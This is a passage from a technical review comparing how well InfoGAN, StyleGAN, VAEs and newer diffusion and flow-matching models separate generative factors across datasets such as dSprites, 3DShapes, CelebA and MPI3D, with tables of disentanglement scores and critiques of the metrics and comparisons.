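Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, made every code number discrete. Each number has its own list $V_j$ of ten learned values, and the encoder's estimate $E(x)_j$ moves to the nearest one:

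$$z_j = \arg\min_{v \in V_j} \lvert E(x)_j - v \rvert$$

"Disentanglement via Latent Quantization" restricts each number in the latent code to a small set of learned values. It applies this to an InfoGAN-type model with a Wasserstein loss and a StyleGAN-like generator, in which two layers process the code before AdaIN applies it throughout the network. The generator has no other random input, so it can make only a finite set of images, and the argument that a generator with continuous noise cannot produce disconnected groups of images no longer applies. For 3DShapes, the code has 12 numbers with ten possible values each, which gives $10^{12}$ possible codes, far more than the dataset's 480,000 images.

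A grid also prevents the codes from being rotated freely, since a rotation generally moves them off the grid. Relabelling is still possible, but Hsu and colleagues hoped to discourage it with strong weight decay, which keeps the networks' weights small. They conjectured that the simplest map from a grid to the images is close to the true one.

Their modularity score measures how far each code number's information concerns a single factor, and 1 is best.

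| Model | Average | 3DShapes | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-type | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| The same, quantised | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Quantisation improved the InfoGAN-type model on all four datasets, but its average score for how easily a linear model could read the factors from the code rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. An autoencoder, which trains by rebuilding real images, gained more from quantisation, with its score rising from 0.40 to 0.76.

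The datasets suit the method because their factors take between 2 and 40 discrete values, even when the underlying property, such as position, is continuous. Hsu and colleagues were concerned that they had fitted their own method to the benchmarks, and called for tests with continuous factors.

### Shape as a continuous number

Most GAN results on dSprites, including those of Lin and colleagues and Nie and colleagues, come from models with only continuous codes, so a continuous code has to represent the three shapes. If that code is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, the generator might draw a square for values below −⅓, an ellipse for values between −⅓ and ⅓, and a heart for values above ⅓.

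If nothing else changes within each third of the code's range, the image shows the shape but not the exact code, and a ninth of the code's variance cannot be recovered. InfoGAN's reward is therefore higher for a generator that also makes the position within each third visible, perhaps by altering the size slightly. Shape would still have its own code, but that code would no longer control only shape, and the MIG for size could fall.

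The order of the shapes also affects some scores. dSprites numbers them 1 for square, 2 for ellipse and 3 for heart. If the generator places the heart between the square and the ellipse, a linear model that predicts these numbers from the encoder's estimates explains only 25% of their variance, although the code determines the shape perfectly. This arbitrary order would lower the scores from linear versions of DCI, but not those based on mutual information or a random forest.

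A model can also get a high average score without finding the shape factor. A model that separates size, rotation and the two positions perfectly but has no code for shape gets a FactorVAE score of 0.8, because the metric's classifier is wrong only when shape is the fixed factor. InfoGAN's best average on dSprites without an extra loss term was 0.82, so that figure alone is weak evidence that it found the dataset's one discrete factor.

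## Whether the separation holds across datasets

Most studies score InfoGAN on dSprites or other rendered images and StyleGAN on photographs of faces. Fewer studies test the same model on several kinds of data, and in those, the rankings often change from one dataset to the next.

### A topological score on three datasets

Zhou and colleagues designed their topological score, which is based on counting holes, to compare different generators on different datasets without labels or an encoder. Suppose a set of images forms the surface of a cylinder, with height and angle as its two factors. Fixing the height leaves a circle, which has one hole, and fixing the angle leaves a straight line, which has none. If a latent dimension controls only height, fixing it at any value leaves a circle. If it also starts to change the angle beyond a certain height, fixing it at different values will leave different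 shapes.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Fix one latent dimension at some value, draw the others at random and generate a set of images.
2. Pass the images through VGG16 and treat the outputs as points. Connect points that lie within a certain distance of each other, increase that distance gradually, and record how long each hole lasts.
3. Repeat this for other values of the same dimension and average the records.
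4. Compare the averages for every pair of dimensions and group the dimensions that are alike.
5. Subtract the similarity between groups from the similarity within groups. A higher result is better.

The argument is about differences between the values of one dimension, but the averaging in the third step smooths out those differences, so the score measures them only indirectly. The score can also fail when two separate factors leave sets with the same holes, though Zhou and colleagues consider this unlikely in complex data.

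Seven of their models ran on both dSprites and CelebA. β-TCVAE is the VAE that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced along with MIG. The figures are means and spreads over five runs.

| Model | dSprites | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, later variant | 23.53 ± 8.14 | 4.73 ± 2.27 |
| β-TCVAE | 14.92 ± 3.46 | 10.66 ± 2.48 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 9.73 ± 4.03 | 0.72 ± 0.27 |
| FactorVAE | 8.66 ± 1.83 | 8.53 ± 4.53 |
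| InfoGAN | 7.42 ± 1.19 | 1.11 ± 0.81 |
| VAE | 7.05 ± 1.25 | 6.98 ± 2.78 |
| β-VAE | 6.53 ± 2.89 | 15.10 ± 8.94 |

InfoGAN-CR drops from third place on dSprites to last on CelebA, while β-VAE rises from last to first. The rankings are more informative than the raw scores, because the score does not adjust for the number of latent dimensions or the dataset. β-VAE's first place is uncertain because its scores vary greatly.

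The gap between GANs and VAEs is clearer on CelebA. Every VAE scores at least 4.73, and no GAN scores above 1.11. InfoGAN-CR scores slightly below two GANs trained with no reward for informative codes (0.83 and 0.85). VAEs make blurrier faces, which may form simpler shapes when VGG16 processes them, so image quality could account for part of the gap.

StyleGAN appears only on CelebA-HQ, the high-resolution version of CelebA, where it scores 1.03 ± 0.24 and Progressive GAN scores 0.68 ± 0.08. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for StyleGAN's architecture. But they used pretrained networks where they could, so the spreads may come from repeated measurements of one network rather than repeated training. The procedure also changes the generator's random inputs one at a time. For StyleGAN these inputs make up Z, but Karras and colleagues expected disentanglement in W.

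In this study, InfoGAN and StyleGAN were run on different datasets. InfoGAN's 1.11 on CelebA and StyleGAN's 1.03 on CelebA-HQ are close, but they don't show which model separates factors better because they come from different images at different resolutions.

### Rotations and polar coordinates

Some factors cannot each have a separate code, and standard datasets tend not to include them. Lin and colleagues noticed this with 3DTeapots, on which InfoGAN-CR does well. The elevation in those images covers only 90 degrees, so no image shows the bottom of a teapot, and two angles are enough to describe every view.

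When a teapot can turn freely in three dimensions, the order of the turns matters. Suppose the spout points along the z axis. A quarter turn about the x axis moves it to the negative y direction, and a quarter turn about the y axis then leaves it there. In the opposite order, the turn about y moves the spout to the positive x direction, and the turn about x leaves it there. Latent codes differ because adding 0.5 to one and 0.3 to another gives the same result in either order. No two codes can therefore represent turns about x and y from every starting position.

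Another way to describe a rotation with independent numbers is to use two angles for the direction of the teapot's own axis and a third for its spin around that axis. But the first two angles must be measured from a reference direction, and any direction will do, so the data allow many equally good solutions, as in the sceptics' argument about rotated codes.

Lin and colleagues trained InfoGAN-CR on teapots in every possible orientation and expected it to fail. Instead, across repeated trials, it learned roughly a system of angles with the vertical as the reference. They suspected that the overhead light in the rendered images marked the vertical direction. When they placed the light at random for each image, the model no longer learned consistent axes or any separation that they could see. FactorVAE failed in a similar way at several settings.

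This is a good example of a small detail of a dataset determining which solution a model finds, but the only evidence is latent traversals judged by eye. Moving the light also added new variation to the images while the model still had five codes, so the loss of a reference direction may not be the only reason for the failure.

The other test used Circular dSprites, a set of 1,080 images, each showing a white disc at one of 27 distances from the centre and one of 40 angles around it. FactorVAE, InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR each had two codes, and all three models mixed distance with angle in both.

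One possible reason is that InfoGAN's codes run from −1 to 1, while an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn. If one code controlled the angle, −1 and 1 would place the disc in the same spot, and $Q$ could not infer which value was used. At the centre, every angle gives the same image. A generator that controls the two factors separately therefore receives a lower information reward than the number of factors would suggest, and one that mixes them may receive a higher one.

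### Correlated factors

dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D contain every combination of their factor values, so knowing one factor reveals nothing about another. In photographs, by contrast, older people more often have grey hair and wear glasses. Tests on these three datasets therefore cannot show whether a model would separate factors that usually change together.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) explained why correlation is a problem using foot length and body height. If a generator has independent codes, and one controls only foot length and another only height, then the two factors are also independent in its output, so it makes too many tall people with small feet. To match the data, it has to mix the factors. The researchers proved this for generators connected to the true factors by a smooth, reversible map.

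Correlated factors are a greater obstacle to separation than the one in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. When the factors are independent, a separated generator is one of many that match the data perfectly. When the factors are correlated but the codes are independent, no separated generator can match the data perfectly, so training to match the data works against separation.

InfoGAN has a possible way out because its generator also receives noise. Let $n$ be a noise value that affects both factors, and let each code add its own contribution:

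$$v_1 = n + c_1, \qquad v_2 = n + c_2$$

If each factor is the sum of its own code, with variance 0.2, and shared noise, with variance 0.8, the two factors have a correlation of 0.8, yet changing $c_1$ still changes only $v_1$. The information reward discourages this solution because $Q$ can infer the two sums from the image but cannot fully recover the codes from them, unless something else in the image reveals the noise. StyleGAN's W avoids the problem differently because its coordinates don't have to be independent, as in the missing-combination argument.

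Träuble and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on 4,260 models. They made five correlated versions of dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D, linking one pair of factors in each, such as object size and viewing angle. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was

$$p(v_1, v_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(v_1 - v_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and all other factors varied freely. At the strongest setting, $\sigma = 0.2$, a pair of values half the range apart is only 4% as likely as a matching pair. At the weakest, $\sigma = 0.7$, even opposite extremes are 36% as likely.

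The study's unsupervised models, the same six kinds of VAE that Locatello and colleagues had used, failed to separate the correlated pair. On 3DShapes with size and viewing angle strongly linked, even the model with the best DCI score among 180 models had two code dimensions that each changed both factors. One followed the line along which size and angle rise together, and the other cut across it. The models could still produce combinations that were very rare in training, so they could vary the two factors separately, but their code dimensions were not aligned with the individual factors.

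A few labels were enough to correct these directions after training, and training on pairs of images that differ in only some factors also helped. Neither remedy is available to an ordinary InfoGAN or StyleGAN. The study included no GANs, so its results support the theory but do not measure how badly either model is affected.

Researchers have since looked for a goal that can be met when factors are correlated. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) introduces similar artificial correlations and replaces independence with factorised support, which requires that every value of one code can occur with every combination of values of the others, however rarely. Factors can therefore be strongly correlated, as long as no combination is missing. Jung and colleagues base their rule for mixing codes on the same idea.

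### Correlations in StyleGAN's training images

Photographs of faces give some direct evidence that correlation between attributes limits StyleGAN's controls. Wu and colleagues found no clean single-channel control for ten attributes, which tended to occur with other features in FFHQ. For example, high cheekbones went with smiling, bags under the eyes with eye size, and big lips with skin colour.

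Correlation doesn't explain every failure. Arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows were among the ten attributes, and the search based on example photographs missed both. A search for channels that affect one region of the face found a separate control for each, so the generator had separated these attributes and the first search had failed to detect it.

The gloss study by Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues shows how a correlation can enter a dataset unnoticed. The study started from an existing collection of more than 1.3 million painterly images, made by copying the look of hand-painted spheres onto other shapes. An artist had painted a different sphere for each level of gloss, so the brushstrokes changed whenever the gloss did. In a preliminary run, the study's StyleGAN2 model showed early signs of grouping images by brushstroke rather than gloss.

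They therefore rebuilt the data. For each painting style, they divided the least glossy painted sphere, pixel by pixel, by a computer rendering of the same sphere. This gave a map of the brushstrokes alone, which they applied to renderings at all seven levels of gloss so that the strokes no longer changed with the gloss.

After training on these images, a linear model could predict gloss from the layer 6 code alone, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and true levels. Scrambling that code harmed the prediction more than scrambling any other layer's. StyleGAN2 therefore separated gloss without labels, but only after researchers who knew which factor they wanted had removed the correlation between gloss and brushstrokes.

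Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also varied the number of painting styles. Path length stayed almost constant, at 54.3 with two styles and 55.2 with five, but the codes became less compact, meaning they clustered less tightly. The researchers concluded that the method could extend to more styles and still separate the factors, but neither path length nor compactness measures separation.

### Local controls in faces, cars and bedrooms

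StyleGAN2's style channels allow a rough comparison between subjects. Wu and colleagues counted the channels that affect one region of the image. For each channel, they found the pixels that respond most when its value changes, and compared them with regions that a segmentation network had marked, such as hair or wheels. They called a channel locally active if its pixels overlapped best with the same region in most of 1,000 images, and with the next most common region no more than half as often.

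| Training images | Resolution | Locally active channels | All feature-map channels | Share | Most affected regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 1024 × 1024 | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 512 × 384 | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 128 × 128 | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% | bed |

The bedroom network has less than a quarter as many locally active channels as the face network. Its lower resolution gives it only 11% fewer channels in total, because the extra layers of a high-resolution generator are narrow. Most of the locally active channels also lie in middle layers, so the smaller channel count explains little of the difference.

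Resolution could still matter in other ways, because the regions of a small image contain less detail. Wu and colleagues also used a segmentation network made for faces on FFHQ and a general one on cars and bedrooms, and a finer or more accurate segmentation makes it easier for a channel to qualify. FFHQ's faces are also upright and centred, so a nose is always in about the same place, while a bed can be anywhere in a room. The counts suggest that StyleGAN2's local controls depend heavily on the subject, but they do not isolate the cause.

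A locally active channel need not be disentangled either. A channel that changed both the length and the colour of hair would count as locally active, but one that controlled only the direction of the light would not. Wu and colleagues examined the ten most localised channels for each of nine regions in the face images and judged 62 of the 90 to have a meaningful effect. They did not report an equivalent figure for cars or bedrooms.

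### Scenes with several objects

InfoGAN assigns each code a fixed role before training, which suits faces better than street scenes, because a face has one nose and one hair colour while a street can contain any number of cars. A code for "the colour of the second object" has no stable meaning if the objects have no order. StyleGAN has a related difficulty, because a style multiplies a whole feature map by one number and so has no direct way to change only one of two similar objects.

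Jung and colleagues tested how much the right assumption matters on 3DShapes, which shows one object per image, and CLEVR, whose rendered scenes contain several simple objects. They kept the networks and losses the same and changed only the rule for mixing the codes of two images. The attribute rule lets a code replace only its counterpart in the other image, while the object rule lets it replace any code there.

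| Mixing rule | 3DShapes: FactorVAE score | 3DShapes: DCI | CLEVR: shape accuracy | CLEVR: colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute rule | 1.000 | 0.887 | 65% | 81% |
| Object rule | 0.634 | 0.127 | 87% | 94% |

Each rule works well on one dataset and much worse on the other. These scores come from an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder, not a GAN, but the controlled test shows that an inductive bias can produce almost perfect separation on one kind of image and very little on another. A high score on 3DShapes, where InfoGAN's assumption of fixed roles holds, is therefore poor evidence of separation on scenes like those in CLEVR.

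### InfoGAN-CR and StyleGAN2 on three rendered datasets

Ren and colleagues tested InfoGAN-CR and several searches of a pretrained StyleGAN2 on the same datasets, which makes their results especially useful here. Two recent papers compare these models with newer ones: one by Jung and colleagues, and *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* by Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026).

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to an image. Chi and colleagues extract 20 small vectors, called tokens, from each image and assign each token a share of this velocity. A penalty on overlap between the shares is meant to make each token control something different.

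The next table combines the results. DCI here refers only to the disentanglement part of the DCI score. Cars3D contains rendered cars with three known factors, and MPI3D-toy is the simplified rendering of MPI3D. DyGA is a diffusion model from 2025.

| Model | Cars3D: FactorVAE score | Cars3D: DCI | 3DShapes: FactorVAE score | 3DShapes: DCI | MPI3D-toy: FactorVAE score | MPI3D-toy: DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
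| FactorVAE | 0.906 | 0.161 | 0.840 | 0.611 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.411 | 0.020 | 0.587 | 0.478 | 0.439 | 0.241 |
| StyleGAN2, closed-form | 0.873 | 0.243 | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.318 |
| StyleGAN2, GANSpace | 0.932 | 0.209 | 0.788 | 0.284 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| StyleGAN2, DisCo | 0.855 | 0.271 | 0.877 | 0.708 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| Jung and colleagues | 0.877 | 0.365 | 0.975 | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.458 |
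| DyGA | 0.941 | 0.414 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |

InfoGAN-CR transfers poorly from dSprites to other datasets. Lin and colleagues measured a FactorVAE score of 0.88 for it on dSprites, but here it scores 0.587 on 3DShapes and 0.411 on Cars3D, where guessing would give 0.33. Its DCI of 0.020 on Cars3D means its codes hardly separate the factors. Part of the drop may come from training, since InfoGAN-CR is sensitive to its settings and Lin and colleagues chose theirs using the dSprites labels.

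Whether InfoGAN-CR outscores FactorVAE also depends on the dataset. On Cars3D, FactorVAE is far ahead, with 0.906 against 0.411. On MPI3D-toy, InfoGAN-CR scores 0.439 and FactorVAE scores 0.152, barely above the chance level of 0.143. This reversal appears in only one of the two scores, since the two models have almost the same DCI on MPI3D-toy.

The StyleGAN2 searches usually beat InfoGAN-CR, but which search is best depends on the dataset and the metric. GANSpace has the highest FactorVAE score on Cars3D, while the closed-form method has the highest on 3DShapes and MPI3D-toy. DisCo has the highest DCI score on Cars3D and 3DShapes, and the closed-form method has the highest on MPI3D-toy. Ren and colleagues also measured MIG, and DisCo scored highest on all three datasets, although its score fell from 0.512 on 3DShapes to 0.222 on MPI3D-toy and 0.179 on Cars3D.

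### How far behind GANs are in 2026

On MPI3D-toy, the best GAN results in the comparison by Chi and colleagues are a FactorVAE score of 0.523 and a DCI score of 0.318, both from the closed-form method. Their own model reaches 0.931 and 0.710. On 3DShapes, the FactorVAE scores are close, at 0.951 against 1.000, but the gap in DCI is still large.

Chi and colleagues' DCI values for the three GAN methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE almost certainly come from Ren and colleagues' 2021 paper or from one that copied it. Chi and colleagues write that they used official implementations where available, but their values match the 2021 ones to the third decimal place, including the spreads, and new training runs would not reproduce them so exactly. The DCI values that Jung and colleagues list for these methods and InfoGAN-CR also match the 2021 paper.

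The origin of the FactorVAE scores is less certain, because the main comparison by Ren and colleagues gives only MIG and DCI. The FactorVAE scores in the 2025 and 2026 papers match, apart from a difference of 0.001 for GANSpace on MPI3D-toy, so these scores also predate the 2026 study. Chi and colleagues are therefore comparing a new model with GAN results that are mostly about five years old. They list neither InfoGAN nor any version of StyleGAN3.

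The newer model also has advantages besides flow matching. It works in the compressed image space of a pretrained network, and its 20 tokens are more than enough for the seven factors of MPI3D. Its scores on that dataset fell to 0.443 and 0.282 with five tokens, below the closed-form method, but rose to 0.907 and 0.649 with ten. Five tokens are too few for each factor to have its own, so the comparison is unfair, but it shows that the lead depends on having enough tokens.

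In Chi and colleagues' full model, each position in the image draws on individual tokens through attention. One ablation replaced this with adaptive group normalisation, which, like StyleGAN's AdaIN, normalises groups of features and lets the code rescale them. On MPI3D-toy, the scores fell to 0.695 and 0.440. On 3DShapes, they fell to 0.865 and 0.684, slightly below DisCo's results with StyleGAN2. The way codes enter the network therefore seems to account for much of the improvement. However, the ablation used a flow-matching model, and attention might not have the same effect in a GAN.

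All three datasets contain rendered images with known factors, so the table doesn't show that GANs have fallen behind on photographs. Chi and colleagues also tested their model on CelebA photographs, where it had an FID of 7.8 and the best score for matching facial attributes to single code dimensions. They compared it with FactorVAE and four diffusion models, but no GANs.

In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) used a different, label-free test on CelebA. They trained each model several times and counted the features that appeared in every run. Their method is a normalising flow with an orthogonality penalty. Simon and colleagues had left open how to enforce orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions, but Galperin and Köthe enforced it for images with 12,288 values, using an estimate that made training take about 2.5 times as much computation as for an ordinary flow.

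Up to 150 of its features recurred between runs, compared with at most 16 for tuned versions of β-VAE and none for ordinary flows. A recurring feature need not match a factor that people would name, and Galperin and Köthe describe their interpretations as tentative. But the test addresses the sceptics' complaint that repeated training on the same images can give different codes, and researchers can apply it to photographs whose factors nobody has listed. Galperin and Köthe did not include InfoGAN or StyleGAN in their comparison.
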